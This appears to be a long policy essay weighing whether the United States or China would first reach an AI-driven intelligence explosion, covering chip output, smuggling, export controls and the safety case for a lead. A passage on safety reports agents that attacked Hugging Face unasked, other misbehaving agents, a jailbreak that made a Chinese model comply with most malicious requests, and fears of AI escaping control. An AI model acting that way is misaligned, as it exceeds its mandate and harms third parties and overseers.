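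The group thought China couldn't make its own chips in time to escape this. Huawei's best chips depended on silicon from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and China's own manufacturer, SMIC, lacked the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. China's larger electricity supply wouldn't help much before 2028 either, because it had too few chips to use the extra power.

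The group also did not think that talent could make up the difference. Research secrets leak quickly in both directions, and American companies recruit from all over the world. Compute also limits how much good researchers can achieve. In the group's model of an intelligence explosion, making the research workforce 1,000 times larger, with every member as good as the best human researchers, speeds up progress only 25-fold. The group argued that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times would hardly matter by comparison.

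This forecast depends on timing. The group says that China will be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion doesn't come until the 2030s. *Why America Wins* therefore supports the claim that an explosion would start in the United States, but gives no reason to think that it couldn't happen elsewhere.

### How the forecast has held up

Most of the numbers have moved in America's favour, but the part about merging hasn't happened.

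| Premise | What the group estimated or expected in 2025 | Evidence from 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China's share of AI compute | 15%, steady through 2027 | About 10% |
| Leading American project's share | 15–20% in 2026–27 | 10–15% at the end of 2025, and rising |
| Chinese merger of compute | Starts in 2026, nearly complete by 2027 | No concerted move |
| Chinese chipmaking | Too slow to matter by 2027 | Huawei makes under 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia |
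| China's lag in models | 3–6 months | About 3–7 months on public models |

Part of the fall from 15% to 10% comes from a change in what analysts count, but other estimates also show a wide gap. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at about nine to one. Chinese chipmaking has done even worse than the group expected. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as it could get from Chinese factories that year, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would reach only about 11%.

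The gap between single projects is smaller than these national figures suggest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. China as a whole had roughly 1.7 to 2 million, counting smuggled chips. A single Chinese project with two-thirds of that would have had 1.1 to 1.3 million, about as much as Anthropic and not far below OpenAI. The American leader's margin would have been 1.3 to 1.5 times, slightly less than the group had forecast, because OpenAI's share was still below 15%.

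The margin could have been smaller still, because smuggling is hard to measure. If smuggled compute was at the top of the range in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a merged Chinese project would have had slightly more compute than OpenAI. OpenAI also used about half of its compute to serve customers. A national project with no customers could therefore have put more compute into research and training than OpenAI did, though OpenAI could have switched some of its chips to that work. The American margin has probably widened since, because OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026.

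But there is no merged Chinese project. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute, and its main AI plan aims to spread AI through the economy and never mentions superintelligence. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is at most 7% of what the merged project would have needed.

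This makes it puzzling that the lag forecast was accurate. The group expected China to stay within six months partly because it thought China would merge its compute. China hasn't done so, but its models are still within about six months. Either pooling compute in a single project matters less than the group thought, or leaks matter more.

Both are plausible. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models, so a country with less compute overall can still build competitive ones. The shortage instead limits how many approaches its companies can try and how widely they can deploy the results. As for leaks, Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train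 their own models.

If RAND is right, the American advantage would matter more in an intelligence explosion than it has so far, because automated research would consist of trying many approaches and running many copies. The short lag in published models would then be a poor guide to who reaches superintelligence first.

The argument about talent is weaker than the group suggests. If a thousandfold increase in talent makes research 25 times as fast, and the same relationship holds for smaller increases, then doubling talent makes it about 1.4 times as fast and quadrupling talent about 1.9 times. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. On these rough numbers, a fourfold Chinese advantage in talent would cancel the American advantage in compute.

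But nobody has shown that China has such an advantage, and the group assumed it only for the sake of argument. Chinese companies have used their talent to save compute. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes how heavily they rely on designs that activate only part of a model for each token. Human talent should also matter less as AI systems do more of the research.

The forecast that the United States will reach superintelligence first looks sound if an intelligence explosion starts in the next two years or so. It is less secure if the explosion starts later, and at any date if China can steal the results.

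### Why some people say the United States must lead

Aschenbrenner is less confident about chips than the AI Futures Project. Writing a year earlier, he thought that China's older manufacturing process was good enough for AI, that electricity would limit the largest projects more than chips would, and that China could build faster. The Huawei figures are evidence against his view on chips. But he worried most about theft. He expected Western companies to develop much better methods and Chinese spies to then steal them, because the companies' security was so poor.

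He gives two main reasons why losing would be a disaster. Superintelligence would give whoever had it overwhelming military power, and a dictator could use it to rule permanently. A lead would also make the technology safer to develop, since a country that is well ahead can slow down without being overtaken.

Anthropic makes a similar case in *2028* (2026), a policy paper that sets out two scenarios. In the first, the US government closes the gaps in its export controls, stops Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models, and promotes American AI abroad. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, so China can't match that year's best models until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the government does too little, Chinese companies stay within a few months of American ones, and China gains the advantage by adopting AI faster in its economy, army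 and security services.

The paper calls for a much bigger lead than the present one. Anthropic thinks this is achievable because Chinese companies depend heavily on smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and American models. It cites a study that found stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, restated the case in September while calling for AI companies to slow down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes pacing, or limiting how fast frontier capabilities grow, without giving up the American lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reply, highlights Amodei's condition that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. Amodei also asked Washington not to sell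 China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

### Who profits from the argument

Several of the people who make this argument stand to gain from it. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American spy agencies in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later decided it was a sales pitch. In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the Trump administration's AI plan, to argue for policies ranging from faster data centre construction to looser copyright rules. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. It reportedly manages more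 than $1.5 billion.

Anthropic would also benefit from the measures it recommends, because they would hold back Chinese companies that sell similar models for less. Anthropic filed a draft for a stock-market listing in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

On the other hand, Anthropic has given up some business for its position. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate on the company's behalf that it refuses to serve firms anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese entities. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic, so the outlet's criticism doesn't come from a commercial rival.

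Commercial interests can also favor different policies. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, and it too says that doing so is how America wins. A financial motive is a good reason to check a company's evidence, especially on matters that only the company can see, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is false. The forecast also rests mostly on compute figures from groups that don't sell AI.

### Would a lead bring overwhelming power?

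Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, because automated scientists would do decades of military research in that time. Even nuclear weapons might not protect the weaker side if the stronger one could find its submarines and disable its missiles.

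Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that being much more powerful is enough for a decisive strategic advantage, Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and its later war in Iraq, but it failed to get the governments it wanted. China is far stronger than any of those opponents were.

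The two sets of examples are compatible. A large lead might let one country destroy another's army without letting it decide how the other is governed afterwards. That military advantage is enough to make a Chinese lead frightening to Americans, but it is much less than the United States would need to settle the world's future on its own terms.

How quickly a better model becomes military power is also disputed. Anthropic says a government could put new AI capabilities into the field within weeks. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied to the company's paper in his newsletter, ChinAI. His reply, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, accuses the company of treating this and other unproven assumptions as articles of faith. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. China is also slow to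 adopt some technologies (its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, for example), so it is doubtful that China would pull ahead just by matching American models.

A reader commented on Ding's article that it barely considers the possibility of AI improving itself and quickly becoming far more capable. That objection has become stronger since May, because METR has found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before. But faster progress in a laboratory doesn't automatically speed up an army. Bauschard notes that somebody still has to find the minerals for AI-guided drones, build the factories and train the units that fly them.

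Anthropic's claim is most convincing for cyberattacks, where the weapon is software. Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with Claude Mythos Preview than in all of 2025, and an attacker with the same access could have looked for those bugs to exploit them. For drones and submarines, Ding's slower timetable seems more likely unless AI also transforms manufacturing.

The argument about dictatorship depends less on which country is ahead. Both Aschenbrenner and Anthropic point out that authoritarian rulers have always needed soldiers and police, who may refuse orders. Automated surveillance and robotic forces could remove that limit, and a government could use them on its own population without leading any other country. Ding accepts the danger to people living under such governments but thinks Anthropic exaggerates how far it would spread. In his view, expecting AI to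 make countries authoritarian repeats the mistake of expecting the internet to make them democratic.

He also rejects the choice between an American and a Chinese future as too simple. The American company Perplexity offers its subscribers a model from Moonshot, so the two countries' products are already mixed.

### What counts as leading

Bauschard complains that people who call for a lead in AI rarely say what kind. A country could be ahead on benchmarks and behind in robotics, or have the best model in September and lose the lead in October. He wants to know which capability matters, how large the gap is and how long it will last.

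This is a fair criticism of many speeches and, for the most part, of Amodei's essay. Anthropic's policy paper does better. It names four areas of competition: the capability of models, their use at home, their spread abroad, and political stability during the economic changes that AI brings. It ranks capability first and sets a target of a 12 to 24 month lead. But Anthropic accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster, so even that lead wouldn't guarantee the result it wants.

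The vagueness is easier to remove for an intelligence explosion, because the lead that matters is in automated research. A country could have that lead while being behind in factories, phones and published models. Ding and Bauschard doubt that it would bring the other advantages.

### Would a lead make AI safer?

Aschenbrenner argues that a longer lead over China would leave more time for safety. During an intelligence explosion, a company might need to stop for six months to check that it can still control its systems, or move much of its compute from making them more capable to making them safe. It could do this with a two-year lead, but with a two-month lead it would be too afraid of losing. He says a large lead would let the company "cash in" parts of it this way.

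Anthropic adds that a close race would discourage safety rules as well as voluntary caution. It also argues that Chinese companies take less care. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results by 2025. When American government testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while American models complied with 8%.

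Those compliance rates concern misuse by people. They are weak evidence of whether a company could keep control of a superintelligent system, and American companies have a poor record on this. Amodei's essay describes how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to, and adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Parrack reports that OpenAI has since warned more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. In the passage on China that Bauschard quotes, Amodei writes that Chinese projects would run the risks that "US companies are carefully preventing", but his own account of the summer's incidents makes this hard to accept.

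Being first matters little if nobody can control the system. Bauschard finds it odd that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but treats AI as a weapon its owner can control when he discusses China. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson compare deploying superintelligence before anyone can align it to stockpiling nuclear weapons without protection against accidental detonation. Mateusz quotes another critic's distinction between an arms race, where the winner is better off than the loser, and a "suicide race", where both lose if either finishes.

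People who want an American lead mostly accept that control comes first. Clark (2025), speaking for Anthropic in the House of Representatives, called winning necessary but not sufficient. But they argue that somebody will probably build superintelligence anyway, and that a country with time to spare is more likely to build it safely.

That reply works only if the lead is long enough and the leader uses it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But he also says democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, and a lead of three to seven months isn't enough for a one-year slowdown. The United States would first have to widen its lead, as Anthropic proposes, or persuade China to slow down too. Parrack argues that the compute advantage allows a longer slowdown than the lag in models suggests.

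The United States could also lead China without any one American company having a secure lead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release models of similar quality within weeks of one another. Even if China were two years behind, any of the three that stopped for six months could lose its position to the other two. Aschenbrenner's safety margin therefore exists only if American companies slow down together, which is why Amodei's plan includes coordination among them.

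Ding doubts that a larger lead is safer. He cites a mathematical model of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues in which extra competitors increase the danger when capability matters little to the outcome, but can reduce it when capability matters a lot. He also warns that stricter chip controls will make China less willing to cooperate on safety. Anthropic instead expects China to be more willing to negotiate when it is far behind. Neither gives evidence that would settle the disagreement.

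### Could a lead produce a lasting settlement?

Aschenbrenner would offer China a treaty only once it is clear that the United States will win. He thinks an earlier agreement between equals would be unstable, since either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. Nuclear arms control in the 1980s was different because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so a little cheating changed little. Under his proposed deal, China would accept limits on dangerous AI and receive peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference. His model is the nuclear nonproliferation system, in which countries that gave up the bomb got help with nuclear power.

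Before China accepts, however, it may decide to act while it still can if it believes that an American lead will soon become permanent. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that China might move against Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects. Mateusz reports that Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* makes a similar argument. If superintelligence gives the first country a decisive military advantage, and governments know this, the rival has every reason to strike first. Aschenbrenner himself expects strong incentives for first strikes but thinks a long lead would reduce them, while his critics think it could create them.

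Arbel and Tokson doubt that the AI race can produce a victory on which to base a settlement. The space race ended when somebody reached the Moon, but AI competition has no such end point. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first of a new kind of model that reasons at length before answering, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. OpenAI had kept its methods secret, but the release alone showed competitors that the approach worked. Arbel and Tokson argue that the United States could never win for good without conquering or crippling China.

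Anthropic agrees that there is no finish line and describes a continuing contest for advantage. The objection is stronger against the White House, whose AI plan compares the contest to the space race, and against Aschenbrenner, who treats superintelligence as the finish line. He would answer that a system which rapidly improves itself is unlike any earlier technology. Arbel and Tokson think that limits on hardware and electricity would still give rivals time to catch up. They may be right, but Chan and colleagues' estimates do not rule out a period of strong acceleration, during which a few months could matter a great deal.

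The essay *America First* (August 2026) explores another consequence of the argument about leaks. If Chinese companies advance largely by copying American models, they may be able to keep up but not take the lead. Slower American progress would then slow them too, and the fear of losing the race would be a weaker reason to hurry. The essay admits that this is speculation, because nobody has measured how much Chinese companies' progress depends on American models.

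### When the forecast and the recommendation come apart

Mateusz separates four claims that supporters of racing tend to run together:

- AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
- It would be good for the United States to have that advantage.
- The United States can get it soon enough to justify the effort.
- Racing for it is the best choice even after other countries react.

Someone can accept the first three and reject the fourth. Suppose an American company automates AI research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project forecasts. If the company then loses control of its systems, or China attacks to stop it, racing was a mistake even though the forecast was correct. The AI Futures Project worries most about AI that doesn't do what its makers intend, and would prefer an international agreement on developing AI responsibly. It recommends stricter chip controls to people who care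 mainly about beating China.

The recommendation could be right even if the forecast is wrong. Anthropic's reasons for wanting democracies to lead concern repression and military power, and they would be just as good or bad if China were ahead, though the United States would then have to catch up or negotiate from a weaker position.

The forecast can even weaken the case for hurrying, because a more secure American lead leaves more room for caution. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* disputes the claim, often made by American politicians and lobbyists, that safety rules would let China win. Its argument starts from the fact that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China.

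This holds only if the lead can't be stolen. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could take American models or research secrets overnight, and says the leading companies aren't on course to protect themselves against a hostile state. Aschenbrenner thought that a stolen copy of an automated AI researcher would let China start its own intelligence explosion, and perhaps finish first by being less careful.

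## The view that China could do it without the United States

Stealing an automated AI researcher would be China's quickest way to get one, but China might also build its own. People who think it could do so reject the claim that the United States is necessary for an intelligence explosion, whether or not they think China would get there first.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors how he plans to get there at a private meeting in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, notes that DeepSeek did not confirm the transcript. But 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, report that an institutional investor in the company vouched for the transcript.

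Liang compared AI development to a staircase. The step in 2025 was models that reason at length before answering, and in 2026 it was agents. He expects the next step to be continual learning, which would let a model keep learning after its main training. After that he expects a "singularity", when a model can do its own research and develop its own successor. That would be a software-driven intelligence explosion, and Liang thinks a Chinese company can reach it.

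### The case for China

Chinese companies have stayed within months of American ones with far less compute. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind, with a twentieth of the compute. That is a longer lag than most measurements have found. He thought the apparent differences in talent, models and applications all resulted from the difference in compute. If so, Chinese researchers already know enough and mainly need more chips.

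China also has plenty of researchers. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026, in testimony published by Brookings, that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at leading AI conferences in 2022. He accepts that Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, but thinks this can't explain all their progress, because American researchers recognise real innovations in the companies' papers.

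Electricity is an even clearer advantage for China. Kyle Chan said that China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80% of it solar and wind. The International Energy Agency expects American data centres to use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of about 49 gigawatts. Even if the plants China added in 2025 averaged only a fifth of their capacity, they could supply more than twice that amount.

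The Chinese government could also get more out of its chips by pooling them. Liang complained that China spreads its resources thinly and wastes some of them because it has far too many companies building large models, while the United States has perhaps three. At the end of 2025, a project with two-thirds of China's compute would have had about as much as Anthropic.

### Why the starting date matters

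A software-driven intelligence explosion would run mostly on chips that already exist, so China's chances depend on when it happens. In 2027 or 2028, China would have to rely on a small stock of chips, many of them foreign. By the 2030s, it could have far more chips of its own.

People who expect the United States to win an early race often accept that China could reach superintelligence without it. In a comment on the post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a member of the *AI 2027* team gave China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States in compute and AI capabilities after 2030. By then China might be able to make extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips, and American companies might be running short of electricity. The blog Astral Codex Ten also predicts that China will solve its chip shortage in the 2030s.

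To have an intelligence explosion, China needs a certain amount of compute, regardless of how much the United States has. It could reach that amount years before it caught up with the United States. It would need a lot of compute relative to the United States only to have an intelligence explosion first.

METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. This makes an early start on the software-driven path more likely, which lowers China's chances of being first.

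### How many chips China can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Each Huawei chip has about a seventh of the rated compute of an Nvidia chip, so the total computing power of Huawei's output would be under 4% of Nvidia's.

Even this output depends on foreign parts. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese companies can probably supply. The remaining 510,000 use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of this memory in late 2024, before American restrictions took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

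| Year and source of memory | Huawei's output, in H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026, all sources | 880,000 | under 4% |
| 2026, Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | just over 100,000 | about 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | about 1 million | about 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled memory | about 11 million | about 11% |
| 2030, with a very rapid Chinese expansion | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

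Huawei could fall further behind Nvidia before it starts to catch up. Chinese memory production should grow quickly, but Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, has no EUV lithography machines and fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

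Other Chinese chipmakers would add to these totals, but not enough to change the conclusion. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, Huawei gets about two-thirds of the high-bandwidth memory that China's two main producers make in 2028. If Huawei's Chinese rivals used the rest equally well, China's production that year would be closer to 1.5 million H100-equivalents than to 1 million. The comparison also leaves out the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves.

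China could remain far behind the United States in 2030 and still have several times the compute of today's leading companies, which matters for whether it could have an intelligence explosion at all. Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, roughly seven to ten times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025 and not far below the 20 million that manufacturers had sold worldwide by then. The estimate assumes that China starts 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030. If it starts only 1.4 million, another forecast that Epoch AI cites, and the rest of the calculation stays the same, Huawei would make about 8 to 13 million, still several times what OpenAI had.

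Huawei hopes to improve its chips by stacking layers of circuits, which would pack in more transistors without better lithography. Its first AI chip built this way is due in 2030. But Nvidia reportedly plans to stack more advanced circuits in 2028, so stacking may help China build a capable chip without helping it catch up.

### What Chinese chips can do

Huawei's chips are less of a handicap for running models than for training them. How fast a model runs often depends on how fast a chip can move data through memory, and Huawei is closer to Nvidia on this measure. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that Nvidia's GB300 does the work of three to five Huawei chips when running a model, but eight to ten when training a large one. Automated researchers would spend much of their compute running models, which helps China, but they would also have to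 train models to test their ideas, and then train their successors.

Chinese companies have had trouble with that training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, so it went back to Nvidia chips.

Training on Chinese chips has progressed since. In June 2026 the delivery company Meituan said it had trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 of them. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token. Cunningham calculates from that figure and the amount of training data that the training took about 10^25 operations, which 50,000 older Huawei-class chips could do in about 33 days. He finds Meituan's account plausible, but LongCat scores well below the best models.

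Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips could train a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days. The same number of GB300s would in theory take about five days. The final training run may use a fifth or less of the project's total compute, because researchers first have to test designs and data on smaller models.

This slowness would be a bigger disadvantage in an intelligence explosion. Each new generation of AI researcher might have to wait for its training run to finish, and Ord's work on generation times suggests that such delays limit how fast progress can become. China could use more chips for each run, but it would then have fewer for experiments.

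Huawei's Horinger data centre gives an idea of how much compute China can put in one place. It has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times the rated compute of the 50,000 new Huawei chips in Cunningham's example. The data centre could probably train a model like Kimi K3 if Huawei kept it running reliably and let one developer use all of it. But it has only 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about 12% of what Colossus 2 has now.

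Extra electricity can't make up for this shortage of chips. Horinger uses about 170 megawatts for its chips, or roughly 2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the million H100-equivalents that Huawei might make in 2028 would need about 2 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the generating capacity China adds each year.

### Smuggled and imported chips

Foreign chips make up much of the difference. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents of compute were smuggled into China through 2025. That is about a third of China's total compute and three-quarters of what Huawei will make in 2026. The true figure could be as low as 290,000.

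Trade records suggest that some smuggled chips reach China through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI says the mismatch is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company needed Huawei's chips less than its bigger competitors did because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

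If China used these chips to start an intelligence explosion, it would have done so without American AI companies, and the chips would keep working even if those companies shut down. But China would still have relied on American technology, because American engineers designed most of the chips. It also couldn't count on getting more of them if the supply of new American chips stopped. The claim that China can do it alone is therefore stronger for the chips already in the country than for the ones it would need to keep growing.

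China could also buy some American chips legally. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire describes the Trump administration's December 2025 decision to approve sales of Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip it had ever allowed China to buy. The H200 has the same rated compute as the H100, so a million of them would provide as much compute as all the chips Huawei could make in 2028 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

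But conflicting rules hindered the sales. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, Chinese customers had to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing told technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. Nvidia said it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data centre market. Chinese regulators had earlier banned purchases of two weaker Nvidia chips, the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. IFP, an American think tank, says the bans were ostensibly meant to promote Chinese alternatives.

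### What export controls have slowed

Export controls have done the most damage to China's chip production. They keep SMIC from buying the best lithography machines and Huawei from legally buying foreign high-bandwidth memory. They also push Chinese companies towards hardware that is harder to use. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will still prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

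Smuggling weakens export controls considerably. Astral Codex Ten cites an IFP projection that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, but only ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Legally selling China better chips would reduce the American advantage further, to about twofold in one of IFP's scenarios.

The controls have had much less effect on the quality of Chinese models. Chinese companies have found ways to use fewer operations per token, compress their models and share work among many weaker chips. It is less clear whether the shortage made the companies more efficient. Kyle Chan says they have put more effort into efficiency largely out of necessity. Astral Codex Ten replies that American companies are trying just as hard, and that Chinese models don't do more with the same compute.

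People also disagree about the long-term effect of the export controls. Kyle Chan thinks the controls slow China's AI now but may speed up its chipmaking later, because they convinced Chinese leaders that the country couldn't rely on foreign suppliers. Chinese companies had 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. According to Astral Codex Ten, China would have pursued independence anyway and used American chips in the meantime.

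Both views are partly right. In 2014, years before the main export controls, China set out to lead the world in every major part of the chip industry by 2030. But the controls clearly gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips they had previously avoided. Chinese chipmakers' rising market share is weak evidence that their chipmaking has improved, since it also reflects Nvidia's lost sales. Huawei would still be far behind in 2030 even on Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions, so if the controls do backfire, they will probably do so too late to affect an intelligence explosion this decade.

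The American government may also loosen its export controls on chips. After China cut off exports of rare earth minerals and magnets, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States had to resume some Nvidia sales to get those shipments restarted. The timing argument therefore depends partly on trade negotiations and partly on how quickly Chinese engineers can improve their factories.

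### Is China trying?

Chinese leaders don't seem to be aiming for an intelligence explosion. Kyle Chan told Congress that they want to use AI throughout the economy rather than build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. China's national plans emphasise manufacturing, health care, education, scientific research and government services. Robotics is a priority in the latest five-year plan and a main target of a $138 billion state investment fund.

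Astral Codex Ten calls China's strategy "fast follow". China accepts that its models will lag by a year or two while it builds up its chip industry over about a decade, and tries to use those models more widely than the Americans use theirs. This plan would be reckless if Chinese leaders expected a better model to improve itself into superintelligence, so the essay concludes that they mostly don't.

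A government that did expect an intelligence explosion but couldn't get enough chips might behave in much the same way. Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia purchases are better evidence that it doesn't expect one soon, because a government preparing for an intelligence explosion in 2027 would want every chip it could get. The restrictions make more sense for a country that expects the important competition to last well into the 2030s.

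DeepSeek is more ambitious. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, a translation of selected answers, Liang says the company builds its models first of all to be useful to itself. Each model should help its researchers develop the next one faster, and he considers this the quickest route to AGI. He says AI can't yet do this work without people but is already very useful. He doesn't expect a critical point, but says progress could become non-linear as AI accelerates AI research. This is more cautious than his talk of a singularity, and closer to the gradual acceleration that economists' equations predict.

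DeepSeek is short of nearly everything this would take. According to 凤凰网科技, it had compute equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the gap was probably much larger than the twentyfold one Liang described. He said DeepSeek would need 50,000 GB300s just to train a model as large as the biggest American ones, and that it couldn't afford to do so even if it spent all 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) of its new funding.

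People are a constraint too. Liang said half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, slow work that its models evidently couldn't take over. He also had no working method for continual learning, the step he expects to make general intelligence easy to achieve, and he said nobody else had one either.

Kyle Chan says Alibaba has far more money and also talks about achieving AGI. It plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, though Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. Chan thinks most of the Chinese industry cares more about efficient models, wide adoption and robots than about AGI. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that in January Chinese technology leaders were lowering expectations about the race.

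China could still have an intelligence explosion that its government didn't plan. American companies began automating their research without waiting for a national programme, and a Chinese company could do the same. But chips are so scarce in China that government priorities and supplier decisions matter more there. Huawei reportedly allocated DeepSeek only 16,000 of its newest chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. At half an H100 each, the 16,000 chips would add about 8,000 H100-equivalents.

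Chinese leaders could also change their minds. If an American company visibly began an intelligence explosion, they might decide within weeks that superintelligence was real. They couldn't build chip factories that quickly, so at first they could only take control of the chips already in the country.

### Has the state pooled its chips?

There are signs that China is connecting and coordinating its compute, but no clear evidence that it has put a large share of it into one AI project. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) describes a government-led expansion of computing centres across the country's regions. According to official figures, China had 788 exaflops of AI compute in June 2025, which is about 800,000 H100-equivalents. The research firm IDC expects the total to reach 2,782 exaflops, or about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, by 2028.

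China has also linked many of its computing sites. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by an infrastructure company, reports that a network connecting 40 cities went into operation in December 2025 and supposedly achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. That figure is somewhat doubtful, because the chips in a large training run need to exchange data constantly. More importantly, linking the chips doesn't change who gets to use them, since their owners still have their own customers and projects.

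Pooling chips would be easier for automated research than for training one huge model. Cunningham notes that chips from different Chinese manufacturers use incompatible software and can't easily work together on a single training run. They could still run separate copies of a model or separate experiments. A government that took over the country's chips could therefore assign a mix of them to automated researchers and save the largest clusters of matching chips for training.

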